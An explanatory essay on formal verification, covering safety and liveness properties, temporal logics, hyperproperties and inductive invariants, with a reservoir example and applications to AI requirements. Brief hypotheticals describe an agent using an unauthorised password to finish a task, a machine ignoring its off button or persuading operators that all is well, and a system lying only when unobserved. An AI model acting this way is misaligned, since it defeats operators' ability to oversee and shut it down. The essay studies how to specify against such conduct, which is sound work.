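# Keeping a property true versus reaching a goal: formal tools for AI safety over unlimited time

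## How does keeping a condition true differ from reaching a goal?

Many requirements on machines and programs describe a goal to reach, such as sorting a list, landing on a runway or warming a room to 20 degrees. Others describe a condition that has to stay true for as long as the system runs. Two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track, and an insulin pump must keep a patient's blood sugar within limits. Researchers in program verification, control engineering and AI planning treat these as different kinds of requirement, because a method that works for reaching a goal can fail at keeping a condition true. The difference matters for AI safety too. For example, people want an AI system never to act outside its authority, and they can never mark that requirement as done.

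### A reservoir with a slow gate

A small reservoir illustrates the difference. Its water level is a whole number from 0 to 7. The reservoir is empty at 0 and overflows at 7, and both count as failures. Each hour the weather adds 0 or 1 unit of water. An open gate releases 2 units an hour and a closed gate releases none. A command to open or close the gate takes effect an hour later.

A *state* is a full description of the system and its surroundings at one moment, as far as the model goes. The water level alone is not a full description here, since level 2 with the gate open and level 2 with the gate closed lead to different levels an hour later. The state is therefore the level together with the gate's position for the coming hour, which gives 16 states. (If rain came in spells, the state would also have to include the recent weather. This model leaves that out.)

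The *environment* is everything outside the operator's control that affects the next state, here the weather. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action, here a gate command, based on what has happened so far. A *run* is the sequence of states the reservoir passes through under a policy, which may never end. One policy has many runs because each sequence of wet and dry hours produces its own.

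Suppose the level is 4, the gate is open, and the goal is a level of 3 or less. In the coming hour the gate releases 2 units and the weather adds at most 1, so the level drops to 2 or 3. The operator therefore reaches the goal within an hour in any weather. The command they send during that hour can't change this, because it takes effect only when the hour is over.

That command matters a great deal if the level must also stay between 1 and 6. A simple threshold policy sends "open" at level 4 or more and "close" at level 3 or less. At level 4 it leaves the gate open, so after a dry hour the level is 2 and the gate is still open. The policy then sends "close" an hour too late, and a second dry hour empties the reservoir. No command sent at level 2 could have prevented this. An operator who sends "close" at level 4 keeps the reservoir from emptying. The table shows both cases over the same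 two dry hours.

| Hour | Threshold policy | Closing early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | level 4, gate open, sends "open" | level 4, gate open, sends "close" |
| 1 | level 2, gate open, sends "close" | level 2, gate closed, sends "close" |
| 2 | level 0: failure | level 2, gate closed |

After one hour the gauge reads 2 in both cases, and both operators have reached the goal. An inspector who checked only that would have no reason to prefer either of them.

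### Programs that stop and systems that keep responding

A sorting program takes a list, returns the same items in order and stops. Its specification gives the correct output for each input. Harel and Pnueli (1985), in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, called programs of this kind "transformational". They used "reactive" for a broad class of systems whose behaviour is much harder to describe. *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems* (2016) quotes their definition, in which a reactive system is supposed to "maintain a certain ongoing relationship, so to speak, with its environment".

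The idea came partly from work on a fighter aircraft. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) recalls advising the engineers who were designing the electronics of the Israeli Lavi jet in the early 1980s. They could give the precise algorithm for measuring the distance to a target. But when Harel asked what happens if the pilot presses a certain button, they would find an answer in one volume of the specification, then a different answer in the other volume for the case where a missile has locked on to a ground target. By the fifth or sixth such question they had to telephone the Air Force, and by the eighth or ninth the Air Force did not know either.

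Measuring a distance is a transformational job, but responding to the button is not, because the button's effect depends on what the aircraft is already doing. A list of inputs and outputs is therefore not an adequate description. One has to describe how inputs and outputs relate over time, as *STATEMATE* (Harel, Lachover and colleagues, 1990) explains in presenting a set of software tools for designing such systems. The reservoir is a small example of this, since a gauge reading of 2 is harmless or fatal depending on which command went out an hour before.

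The contrast is easy to overstate. *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems* objects that a reactive system also works step by step, and that anyone who builds one has to implement some function. This seems right, since the threshold policy is a function from a gauge reading to a command. But applying that function once doesn't give the town what it wants from its reservoir, whereas running a sorting program once gives the user a sorted list.

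Real systems usually have some parts that interact continuously with their surroundings and others that compute an output and stop. *Using Hoare logic in a process algebra setting* (2019) starts from this observation and combines two styles of proof, one for ongoing interaction and one for computing outputs from inputs. An AI agent built on a language model also has both kinds of part. Each call to the model returns text and ends, while the agent keeps exchanging actions and observations with its surroundings.

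### Achievement goals and maintenance goals

Researchers who design software agents, which are programs that choose their own actions to pursue the goals they are given, distinguish between achievement goals and maintenance goals. An achievement goal describes a state the agent should bring about, while a maintenance goal describes a condition it should keep true. For a commuter, getting to work is an achievement goal that ends on arrival, while keeping fuel in the tank is a maintenance goal that continues afterward. The 2024 paper *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* still uses the distinction, illustrating it with "move to A" and "maintain a battery level of at least 10%".

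An agent has to handle these two kinds of goal differently. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, list properties that earlier researchers wanted every goal to have. One is that a goal should not already hold, and that the agent should drop it once it does. This suits the goal of getting to work, but a commuter who dropped the goal of keeping fuel in the tank whenever the tank had fuel would eventually run out.

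In the design that Dastani and colleagues propose, an agent given the goal that a condition be true at some time deletes that goal if its stored information already implies the condition. If the goal is that the condition be true at every time, and it already holds, the agent takes on a standing goal to maintain it, with no end date. If the condition does not yet hold, the agent first takes on a goal to achieve it. Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk, in *A unified interaction-aware goal framework*, add that the standing goal could be relaxed to let the condition lapse briefly.

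Many ordinary tasks combine reaching a goal with keeping a condition true. Dastani and colleagues describe a software assistant that books a meeting. It has to get the meeting into everybody's calendar and then, because people's plans change, keep the participants available until the meeting takes place, negotiating a new time if a key person drops out. Another of their examples is an assistant that must not book any travel until somebody approves the budget. In both examples, the duty to maintain something ends with an event, whereas the reservoir operator's duty has no such end.

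Maintenance goals also affect what an agent may do while nothing is wrong. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2007) argue that an agent can satisfy them only by looking ahead to make sure that its actions do not lead to a violation later. How far ahead it must look depends on the system. At the reservoir, one hour is too short, because from level 4 with the gate open both commands give a level of 2 or 3 after an hour, and the danger appears only in the second hour. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk also discuss what should happen when every way of achieving a goal would violate a maintenance goal. The agent may then have to revise the goal it set out to achieve. For example, a commuter who cannot reach the office on one tank of fuel, and has no filling station on the way, would have to work from home.

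### "At some time" and "at every time"

We can compare the two kinds of requirement exactly only in a setting where both make sense. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) treat every run as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, they repeat its last state forever, so the same definitions cover programs that finish and systems that do not. A requirement is the set of acceptable runs, and a program meets it if all the program's runs belong to that set. A policy for the reservoir must therefore succeed in every possible sequence of weather.

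A run is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and φ is a condition on states, such as "the level is 3 or less".

- Reaching φ means that there is some k for which φ is true in sₖ.
- Keeping φ means that φ is true in sₖ for every k.

Temporal logic, a formal language for stating requirements on a system's runs, uses the operator "eventually" for reaching a goal and "always" for keeping a condition true. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) introduced it to computer science, proposing a method of program verification based on how events depend on time.

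Each operator is the negation of the other, applied to the opposite condition:

not (always φ) = eventually (not φ)

not (eventually φ) = always (not φ)

If the level does not always stay between 1 and 6, then at some time it is 0 or 7, and if it never gets down to 3, then it is 4 or more at every time.

Manna and Pnueli prove a more general version, which also covers requirements that no single state can violate. Their example is a variable whose value must keep increasing. A run that begins 0, 2, 3 is acceptable so far, but a run that begins 0, 2, 1 is not, even though the value 1 is acceptable in itself. They therefore look at the finite beginnings of a run instead of its separate states. For any set of acceptable beginnings, they require every beginning of a run to belong to the set. A run violates this requirement exactly when it reaches an unacceptable beginning at some time.

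The same reasoning extends to policies. If no policy can keep the reservoir from failing when it starts at level 2 with the gate open, this means that for every policy, some weather causes a failure at some time. One dry hour is enough. A problem about keeping a condition true is therefore also a problem about reaching a goal, where the environment is the opponent and failure is its goal.

The operators behave differently when requirements are combined. If a run always satisfies A and always satisfies B, it always satisfies both together. But a run that satisfies A at some time and B at some time may never satisfy them together. For example, a reservoir can stand at 2 on Monday and at 5 on Thursday. The rule for "always" holds for runs but not for policies, so designers may fail if they handle the conditions to be kept one by one. If the gate starts closed, one policy keeps it closed forever.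 Another keeps the level below 7 forever, but in steady rain no policy does both.

Reaching a goal and keeping a condition true also differ in what an observer can confirm when the horizon is unlimited, meaning there is no last step after which the requirement lapses. If the goal is for the reservoir to fall to 3, an observer can confirm success once the gauge reads 3, but can never confirm failure, because the level might still fall later. When the requirement is to keep a condition true, an observer can confirm a failure when it happens but can never confirm success, because the condition might still be broken later. Verification researchers call a requirement a safety property if every violation can be detected in finite time, and a liveness property if no finite beginning can rule it out. With a deadline, an observer can confirm both success and failure for either kind of requirement.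 After 24 hours, for example, anyone can see whether the reservoir met the condition all day.

The threshold policy shows that a long record without failure can be weak evidence of safety. If it starts at level 5 with the gate open and it rains every hour, the level goes 5, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5 and repeats this six-hour cycle while the rain lasts. Ten years of rain would give about 87,600 hours without a failure. Then two dry hours in a row, starting when the level is 4 and the gate is open, would empty the reservoir. Testing every weather pattern in advance is also impractical, because a single day has 2²⁴ possible sequences of wet and dry hours, about 16.8 million. Knowing that a policy will never fail requires reasoning from the reservoir's rules, which involve only 16 states.

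### Requirements on AI that have no end date

Alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what people want, and much of what people want is for certain conditions to stay true. "Never acts outside its authority" and "never disables its own monitoring" apply to every action a system takes for as long as it operates. Suppose an agent finishes a job by using a password it had no permission to use. It has reached its goal but violated the first condition, and someone who inspects only the finished work will not find out.

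The asymmetry described above limits what we can learn from testing. If a system has taken a million actions, all within its authority, that is good evidence about how it will act in similar circumstances. It may be poor evidence about how it will act in different ones, such as when it receives an unusual instruction or a degree of access that nobody gave it during testing.

One proposal centres the field on such conditions by defining alignment science as the study of behavioural invariants, which are stable properties of what intelligent systems do. Researchers often divide alignment into an outer problem, choosing the right objective for a system, and an inner problem, ensuring that the trained system pursues it. Under the proposal, the outer problem is to decide which invariants we want and why, and the inner problem is to establish that the system's internal mechanisms produce them.

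Under this proposal, researchers can study stable behaviour without first settling whether a language model tries or wants anything, or whose values count as "human values". The first question arises because a common definition counts an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. The proposal also has a practical advantage. People may never fully understand a system much more intelligent than they are, but it might still be possible to show that a few properties hold and that those few are enough for safety.

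The proposal uses "invariant" more loosely than computer science does, where the term means a condition that is true in every state the process can reach. Its examples include the human wish for other people's company. It acknowledges that such regularities break down in contrived conditions, but argues that people, on reflection, try to avoid those conditions. This is somewhat reassuring for humans, but less so for an AI system whose users may deliberately seek out contrived conditions. The threshold policy also has a stable property in this looser sense, because it keeps water in the reservoir except in certain dry spells.

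Conditions of this kind do not make a system useful. A system that never acts will never act outside its authority, so its designers also have to specify something it must get done.

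## How is a requirement on an endless process stated?

Specifying an endless process requires two kinds of statement, which Lamport (1977) named in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen.

Lamport was extending earlier work on programs that stop. Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that such a program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop. But few programs that run several processes side by side are meant to stop, so, as Lamport later recalled, he had to generalise both ideas.

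Lamport's first example has a producer process that puts messages into a buffer and a consumer process that takes them out. The buffer holds at most b messages, so the number of messages in it must never go below 0 or above b, which is a safety property. Lamport's model lets the two processes take steps in any order, so it allows a run in which only the consumer takes steps, repeatedly checking an empty buffer. Such a run doesn't violate the safety property, but it has to be excluded to prove that messages get through, usually by assuming that no process waits forever for its turn. Researchers call such an assumption fairness.

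### The exact definitions

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) turned these descriptions into the definitions that are now standard. A requirement is again a set of runs, and they call any set of runs a property. Let P be a property, α a finite beginning and β an endless continuation, and write αβ for the run α followed by β.

- P is a *safety property* if every run outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
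- P is a *liveness property* if for every finite beginning α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

A beginning α is bad if it has no continuation in P. Kupferman and Vardi (2010) call this a "bad prefix" in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* and give a small example. Each state is 0 or 1, and the only acceptable runs are all 0s and all 1s. Any other run must switch from one value to the other, and the beginning that ends just after the first switch is bad. The requirement is a safety property because every unacceptable run has a bad beginning.

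In both definitions, α and β can be any sequences of states, including ones the system could never produce. "The level eventually falls to 3" is therefore a liveness property regardless of what the weather and the gate can do, and a particular reservoir may or may not have it.

Alpern and Schneider point out that the two definitions are asymmetric. When a run violates a safety property, the bad thing happens at an identifiable moment, but the good thing in a liveness property may have no such moment. For example, if a process must make progress infinitely often, the good thing is an endless collection of events.

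They also argue that no looser definition of liveness would be right. Suppose we called P a liveness property even though some beginning had no continuation in P. That beginning would be a bad thing that P forbids, so P would be partly a safety property.

The computer scientist Gordon Plotkin was still unhappy with the definition, because requiring two liveness properties at once may not give a liveness property. "The level eventually stays at 2 forever" and "the level eventually stays at 5 forever" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider accept that nobody can prove a formal definition of liveness correct, since "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well defined.

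### Every property is a safety property combined with a liveness property

Many requirements are neither pure safety nor pure liveness, but Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A run satisfies the original property exactly when it satisfies both parts. Their proof uses topology, but the same argument works in elementary terms.

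Let C be the set of runs in which every finite beginning can be extended to a run in P. A run in C may not be in P, but someone watching it could never be certain of that.

1. *C contains P.* If a run is in P, then each of its beginnings has a continuation in P, namely the rest of that same run.
2. *C is a safety property.* A run outside C has some beginning α with no continuation in P. Every run that starts with α is then outside C, so α is a bad beginning for C.
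3. *Let L consist of all runs in P and all runs outside C. L is a liveness property.* Take any finite beginning α. If α has a continuation in P, the resulting run is in L. If it has none, every run that starts with α is outside C and therefore in L.
4. *The intersection of C and L is P.* A run in L is either in P or outside C, so a run in both L and C must be in P. In the other direction, every run in P is in L by definition and in C by step 1.

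In *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor proved the theorem in a different way and checked each step with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The standard example is "p until q", which means q is true at some moment and p is true at every moment before it. Suppose an inspector is inside the reservoir's outlet tunnel, and the gate must stay closed until the inspector is out. Here p is "the gate is closed" and q is "the inspector is out".

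A run can violate this requirement in two ways. The gate may open while the inspector is still inside, which makes the violation certain at once. Or the gate may stay closed forever while the inspector never comes out. No finite beginning of the second run is bad, because the inspector might still come out later. The safety part C therefore consists of the runs in which the gate never opens before the inspector comes out, including those in which the inspector never does. Alpern and Schneider use "q eventually happens" as the liveness part, which here means that the inspector eventually comes out.

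The construction in step 3 gives a slightly larger liveness part, which also includes runs in which the gate opens too early and the inspector never comes out. C excludes those runs anyway, so the result is the same, and a property can therefore be split in more than one way.

Splitting a property into a safety part and a liveness part is useful because the two need different proofs. A proof of safety usually uses an invariant, while a proof of liveness needs some quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever, such as the number of messages still waiting.

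The theorem would mean much less without that practical difference. Alpern and Schneider also show that any property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties, as long as there are at least two states, but this split doesn't help anyone run a reservoir. For example, if the property is that the level always stays between 1 and 6, the first liveness property contains the runs that satisfy it, plus every run that eventually stays at level 2 with the gate closed. The second contains the runs that satisfy it, plus every run that eventually stays at level 5 with the gate closed. Any beginning can be continued into a run in either set, and the only runs in both sets are those that always keep the level between 1 and 6.

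### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, lets people write properties as short formulas. Pnueli's 1977 proposal had two operators, F for "eventually" and G for "always". He later studied a stronger system with X for "next", because the system without it was inadequate for proving that a condition always holds. Today LTL also has U for "until".

A formula is true or false at each moment of a run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. A condition on states, such as "the level is 3", is true at moment i if it is true in sᵢ. "And", "or" and "not" have their ordinary meanings, and "p → q" means "if p, then q". The four operators work as follows.

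| Formula | Read as | True at moment i if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p is true at moment i + 1 |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at some moment j ≥ i |
| G p | always p | p is true at every moment j ≥ i |
| p U q | p until q | q is true at some moment k ≥ i, and p is true at every moment from i up to but not including k |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at moment 0. The present counts as part of the future, so F p is true if p is true now. X and U are enough to define the other two operators, since F p means the same as "true U p", and G p means the same as "not F not p".

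Under the threshold policy from the previous section, steady rain makes the level go 5, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4 and then repeat. This run satisfies X (level = 4) and G (level ≥ 2). It also satisfies (level ≥ 3) U (level = 2), because the level is at least 3 for three moments and then reaches 2.

Operators can also be nested, and their order matters. G F (level = 2) means that at every moment, the level is 2 then or later, so it is 2 infinitely often. The rainy run satisfies this formula. F G (level ≤ 4) means that from some moment on, the level never exceeds 4. The rainy run violates this one because the level returns to 5 every six hours.

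### Six requirements as formulas

The table translates six common requirements. In the fifth, each state records at most one event, either a payment or an approval. In the last row, "co-safety" means that a finite beginning can confirm success.

| Requirement | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The level always stays between 1 and 6 | G (1 ≤ level ≤ 6) | safety |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | G (request → F answer) | liveness |
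| Every request gets an answer within three steps | G (request → (answer or X answer or X X answer or X X X answer)) | safety |
| The system eventually becomes stable | F G stable | liveness |
| An approval comes before any payment | (G not pay) or ((not pay) U approve) | safety |
| The run reaches a target state | F target | liveness and co-safety |

The second and third rows look similar but behave differently. Without a deadline, no finite beginning of the process can settle whether every request gets an answer, so a customer who has waited ten years for a reply can't prove a violation. Amjad and colleagues show that any beginning can continue in a way that violates the requirement, with requests still coming but no answers, or in a way that satisfies it, with an answer at every step.

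If a request must be answered within three steps, four consecutive states without an answer, starting with the state that contains the request, are enough to prove a violation. Kupferman and Vardi give a general rule that covers this case. A formula is a safety property if its only temporal operators are G and X and "not" applies only to conditions on single states.

Requiring a response by a fixed deadline is stronger than requiring one eventually. A system that answers the first request after one step, the second after two and the third after three, continuing in this way, answers every request, but for any fixed deadline it will answer some requests too late. Pnueli's 1977 paper sets aside questions of timing, such as whether a system will respond within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds.

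Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It must not push anybody into the water, and it must rescue people who have fallen in. Dargasz treats the first duty as a constraint and the second as a task. The duty to rescue needs a deadline because people in this water drown after a short time. The formula G (fallen → F rescued) has no deadline, so it would allow the robot to finish its deliveries first. With a deadline, the duty to rescue becomes a safety property, like the duty not to push.

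"Safety property" is therefore a technical term with no direct link to danger. It covers "never send an invoice in green ink" but not "eventually put out the fire".

The payment formula has a different weakness. It requires an approval before the first payment but then allows any number of payments without another. Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, discuss a similar problem with a lift that should go only to floors where somebody has called it. In their simple version, a call still counts after the lift has answered it, so one call from a floor would permit any number of later visits there.

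To require a new approval for each payment, we can add a second formula:

G (pay → X ((G not pay) or ((not pay) U approve)))

Suppose a rule requires a new approval between each payment and the next. This rule rejects two approvals followed by two payments, which an accountant might accept. A more flexible rule is that payments must never outnumber approvals. This is a safety property, because later approvals cannot undo the violation once there has been one payment too many. But linear temporal logic (LTL) cannot express it, because checking it requires keeping a count that has no upper limit.

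"Eventually stable" allows any number of disturbances before the system settles. If "stable" means a level of 3 or 4, no finite record of the reservoir's levels can prove or rule out that it will settle for good.

### Requirements that a finite beginning can confirm

Unlike keeping a property true forever, reaching a target can be confirmed by observing the target state once. A property P is a *co-safety property* if every run in P has a finite beginning whose continuations are all in P. Equivalently, the runs outside P form a safety property. For example, "the level reaches 7" is a co-safety property, and its negation, "the level never reaches 7", is a safety property. Manna and Pnueli call co-safety properties "guarantee" properties.

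"p until q" is also a co-safety property. If the gate stays closed until the inspector is out, nothing that happens later can violate the property. But it is not a liveness property, because opening the gate too early violates it permanently. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property but not a co-safety property.

Some researchers therefore regard co-safety as the true counterpart of safety. Amjad and colleagues note that it could be an alternative formal version of Lamport's "something must happen", and that van Glabbeek has used it that way. The two are symmetric because every failure of a safety property shows up in finite time, as does every success of a co-safety property. Liveness only means that failure never shows up in finite time.

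Co-safety also avoids Plotkin's objection, because the combined requirement of two co-safety properties is always a co-safety property. If one beginning of a run confirms the first property and another beginning of the same run confirms the second, the longer beginning confirms both.

But this works only for finitely many properties at a time. "At least one message arrives", "at least two messages arrive" and so on are all co-safety properties. Together they require infinitely many messages, which no finite beginning can confirm.

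The same example shows why Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness is still useful. The decomposition theorem is false if we replace liveness with co-safety. If "infinitely many messages arrive" were the intersection of a safety property and a co-safety property, the safety property could not exclude any run, because every finite beginning has a continuation with infinitely many messages. The co-safety property would then be the whole requirement, which is not a co-safety property.

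Some requirements, such as keeping the level between 1 and 6 for the first 24 hours, are both safety and co-safety properties. Amjad and colleagues prove that these are exactly the requirements for which every run eventually yields a definite verdict. "Every request gets an answer within three steps" is not in this group, even though it sets a deadline for each answer, because it can still be violated as long as new requests can arrive.

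### "Shutdown is always still possible"

Each of these requirements applies to runs one at a time, and a system meets it if all of the system's runs do. Deleting runs from a system can therefore never break such a requirement, because the remaining runs still belong to P.

A machine that starts on may stay on or switch off at each step, and once off it stays off. It can therefore reach "off" from every state. If the step from "on" to "off" is removed, the only run left is the one in which the machine stays on forever, which was also a run of the original machine. Every property that held on all runs of the original machine therefore also holds for the new one, even though the new one can never shut down.

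So no set of runs, and therefore no LTL formula, can express the requirement that shutdown always remains possible. The formula F off expresses a different requirement, that every run eventually reaches shutdown, and the original machine does not meet it.

Branching-time logic can express it, because its formulas describe the tree of all possible continuations from each state. The letter A means "on every continuation" and E means "on some continuation". The requirement becomes

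A G E F off

At every moment of every continuation, some continuation from that point reaches "off". Researchers have also extended safety and liveness to such trees of possible continuations, and Manolios and Trefler give a general account that covers both trees and single runs.

Engineers often refine a design by starting with a model that allows several actions and then choosing among them, which removes some possible runs. Any requirement on single runs that held before still holds, but "shutdown is always still possible" may not, so engineers have to check it again after each refinement.

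We can partly avoid this limit if the machine can switch off in a single step. The model's states can then record whether that step is currently available, which makes G (off-step available) an ordinary safety property. Lamport (1998) makes this point about actions in general in *Proving Possibility Properties*. In the example above, removing the step would change what the states record, so the new machine's run would no longer be one of the old machine's runs. This works only if the record is accurate and one step is enough. If shutdown takes a long sequence of steps, having the first step available doesn't guarantee that the later ones will be available.

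Lamport also explains why someone would prove that something is merely possible, such as a user pressing the letter q on a keyboard. Users obviously can do this, but proofs are about a model of the system, and the model may be wrong. If it leaves out an event that the real system can't prevent, proofs about the model may mean little. For example, "whenever somebody presses the off button, the machine stops" is true in a model where nobody can ever press the button.

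### Possibility is weaker than power

Even A G E F off may be weaker than what an operator wants. Suppose that at each step the operator may press the off button, and the machine may obey the button or ignore it. The machine switches off only if the operator presses and the machine obeys. Shutdown is then always possible, because there is always a continuation in which both happen. But the operator can't cause it alone, because if the machine always ignores the button, pressing it has no effect, even if the operator does so forever.

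Alternating-time logic can express the difference. It adds an operator that names one or more participants, and ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F off means that the operator has a strategy that leads to "off" whatever everybody else does. The stronger requirement is

A G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F off

The machine that can ignore its button violates this. A machine whose button physically cuts the power satisfies it.

The reservoir also shows the difference. At level 2 with the gate open, there is a continuation in which the level stays between 1 and 6 forever. One wet hour brings the level to 1, the gate closes, and dry weather keeps the level there. But as the previous section showed, the operator can't force this outcome, because it depends on the weather.

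However, an operator who is able to force a shutdown at every moment may still never do so, perhaps because the machine has persuaded them that everything is fine.

### "Acts the same whether or not anyone is observing"

Some requirements compare runs with each other. For example, people may want an AI system to act the same whether or not anyone is observing it. One run with an observer isn't enough to tell whether the system meets this requirement, because we don't know what it would have done without the observer.

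LTL cannot express the requirement that a system act the same whether or not anyone is observing. The deletion argument does not prove this, because removing runs from a system that always acts the same does not make it act differently. Adding runs can, however. Suppose there were a set of runs P such that a system met the requirement exactly when all its runs were in P. One system has a single run, in which someone is observing and the system always tells the truth. A second system also has a single run, in which nobody is observing and the system always lies. Neither system ever acts differently, so both runs must be in P. A third system that has both runs would then count as meeting the requirement, even though it tells the truth only when someone is observing.

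Clarkson and Schneider (2010) call a requirement on all of a system's runs taken together a *hyperproperty*. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of runs.

HyperLTL extends LTL with names for runs, such as π and π′, so that one formula can refer to several of them. Suppose each state records the system's current task, its action and whether anyone is observing. One way to write the requirement is:

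for all runs π and π′: (G same action) or (same action U different task)

Here "same action" means action(π) = action(π′), and "different task" means task(π) ≠ task(π′). In any two runs, the actions must agree for as long as the tasks have agreed. Observations do not appear in the formula, so this requirement holds even when they differ between the runs.

The finite beginnings of two runs, one observed and one not, are enough to prove a violation. If the system was given the same tasks in both but acted differently, nothing later can undo the violation. But someone needs a record of both beginnings to prove this, including the one from the run nobody was observing. In practice, "observed" therefore has to mean something the system can detect, such as a sign that it is being tested. Researchers can then record both runs and vary only that sign.

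The formula is too strict for systems that act partly at random. A language model may give two different answers to the same question under identical conditions, and this alone would violate the formula. A looser version requires only that every run has a counterpart:

for every run π there is a run π′: G (same task and same action and opposite observation)

A looser requirement is that the system can do anything while observed that it can do while unobserved, and the reverse. Unlike the stricter version, this requirement can fail when we remove some of the system's possible runs, because a remaining run may lose its only counterpart.

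This requirement is also too weak for many purposes, because it compares what can happen but not how often. A system that lies in 1% of observed conversations and 50% of unobserved ones could still satisfy it. To rule that out, a requirement would have to compare probabilities.

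## How can something be proved to hold forever?

The standard way to prove that a condition will always hold is to show that it is true at the start and that no possible step can make it false. This is mathematical induction applied to machines and programs. The proof examines single steps because watching a run can never confirm that the condition will hold forever.

### Start, step and strength

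To prove that a requirement φ is true in every state of every run, we look for a condition I with three properties.

- *Start:* I is true in every state in which a run can begin.
- *Step:* if I is true in a state, it is also true in every state that can come next.
- *Strength:* φ is true in every state in which I is true.

A condition with the start and step properties is an *inductive invariant*. It is true in every state the system can reach, and may also be true in some it never reaches.

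The method comes from work on proving programs correct. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces it to Alan Turing's 1949 paper *Checking a large routine*. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) attaches a statement to each arrow of a program's flowchart. A proof must then show, for every command, that if the statement on the way in is true, so is the statement on the way out.

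Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, adapted this to program text and gave a rule for loops. Suppose a loop repeats some instructions while a condition B is true. If P is true before the loop, and the instructions preserve P whenever B is true, then P is still true and B is false when the loop ends.

Hoare's example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q starts at 0. As long as y is at most r, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The inductive invariant is x = r + y × q. It is true at the start because r is x and q is 0, and each round preserves it because the y subtracted from r is added to y × q. When the program divides 17 by 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 as q takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The loop ends because 2 is less than 5, and the invariant guarantees that 17 = 2 + 5 × 3.

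### A proof for the reservoir

The threshold policy could empty the reservoir after two dry hours. A different policy sends "open" only at level 5 with the gate closed, and "close" in every other state. Suppose the reservoir starts at level 4 with the gate closed.

The requirement itself, that the level is between 1 and 6, can't serve as I because it doesn't have the step property. It is true in 12 of the 16 states, but in three of those it can become false within an hour. At level 6 with the gate closed, a wet hour raises the level to 7. At level 1 or 2 with the gate open, a dry hour empties the reservoir. The new policy never reaches any of these three states from its starting point, so the requirement is an invariant. But it is not an inductive invariant, because knowing only that the level is between 1 and 6 now is not enough to conclude that it will be an hour from now.

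Removing the three states leaves nine. The table shows where each of them leads.

| State | After a dry hour | After a wet hour |
|---|---|---|
| level 1, closed | level 1, closed | level 2, closed |
| level 2, closed | level 2, closed | level 3, closed |
| level 3, closed | level 3, closed | level 4, closed |
| level 4, closed | level 4, closed | level 5, closed |
| level 5, closed | level 5, open | level 6, open |
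| level 3, open | level 1, closed | level 2, closed |
| level 4, open | level 2, closed | level 3, closed |
| level 5, open | level 3, closed | level 4, closed |
| level 6, open | level 4, closed | level 5, closed |

Every state in the two right-hand columns is also in the left-hand column, so the nine states have the step property. They include the starting state, and all of them have a level between 1 and 6. These 18 steps therefore prove that the reservoir never fails in any weather.

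Sometimes one round of removal is not enough, because other states may lead to the ones just removed. With the threshold policy, the same three states go first. Level 4 with the gate open goes next, since a dry hour leads from there to level 2 with the gate open. After six rounds no states are left, which means that wherever the threshold policy starts, some weather makes it fail. In a system with finitely many states, this procedure always gives an answer. The requirement holds if every starting state survives the removal, and otherwise it does not. (A similar calculation can find the policy as well, but here the policy is fixed.)

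### Strengthening an invariant

Most systems have too many states to list, so people describe I with formulas and have to find a formula that works. *Understanding IC3* quotes two strategies from Manna and Pnueli. One is to look for a single stronger condition, such as membership of the nine states. The other, which they strongly recommend whenever it applies, is to prove a series of smaller facts, each of which can rely on the earlier ones. For the reservoir, three facts are enough:

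1. *When the gate is open, the level is 5 or 6.* The policy opens the gate only from level 5 with the gate closed, and during that hour the level stays the same or rises by 1.
2. *When the gate is closed, the level is at most 5.* From level 4 or below with the gate closed, the level rises to 5 at most. From level 5 the gate opens. If the gate is already open, the level is 5 or 6 by fact 1, so it falls to 5 or lower.
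3. *The level is between 1 and 6.* A closed gate never lowers the level, and by fact 2 it raises it to 6 at most. An open gate takes it from 5 or 6 to somewhere between 3 and 5.

Only seven states satisfy all three facts, so the same requirement can have several inductive invariants.

Some facts have to be proved together. Suppose a program swaps the values of x and y at every step, and both start at 1. "x is positive" is not inductive on its own, because y might be −1 before the swap. "y is positive" has the same problem. But the two conditions together are inductive.

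The IC3 algorithm automates much of this work. It searches for a state from which the system could fail, then for a fact that rules out this state and follows from the facts already collected. It repeats this until the collected facts form an inductive invariant or it finds a real failure.

### A quantity that must fall

If Hoare's division program is used to divide 17 by 0, the remainder stays at 17 and the loop never ends. The invariant 17 = 17 + 0 × q remains true forever, but the program never produces an answer. Hoare notes that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates.

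Proving that a system reaches a goal takes a different kind of evidence. Floyd used a quantity, now called a *ranking function*, that gets smaller at every step and cannot do so forever. If y is at least 1, the remainder in the division program is a ranking function, because it falls by at least 1 each round and never goes below 0.

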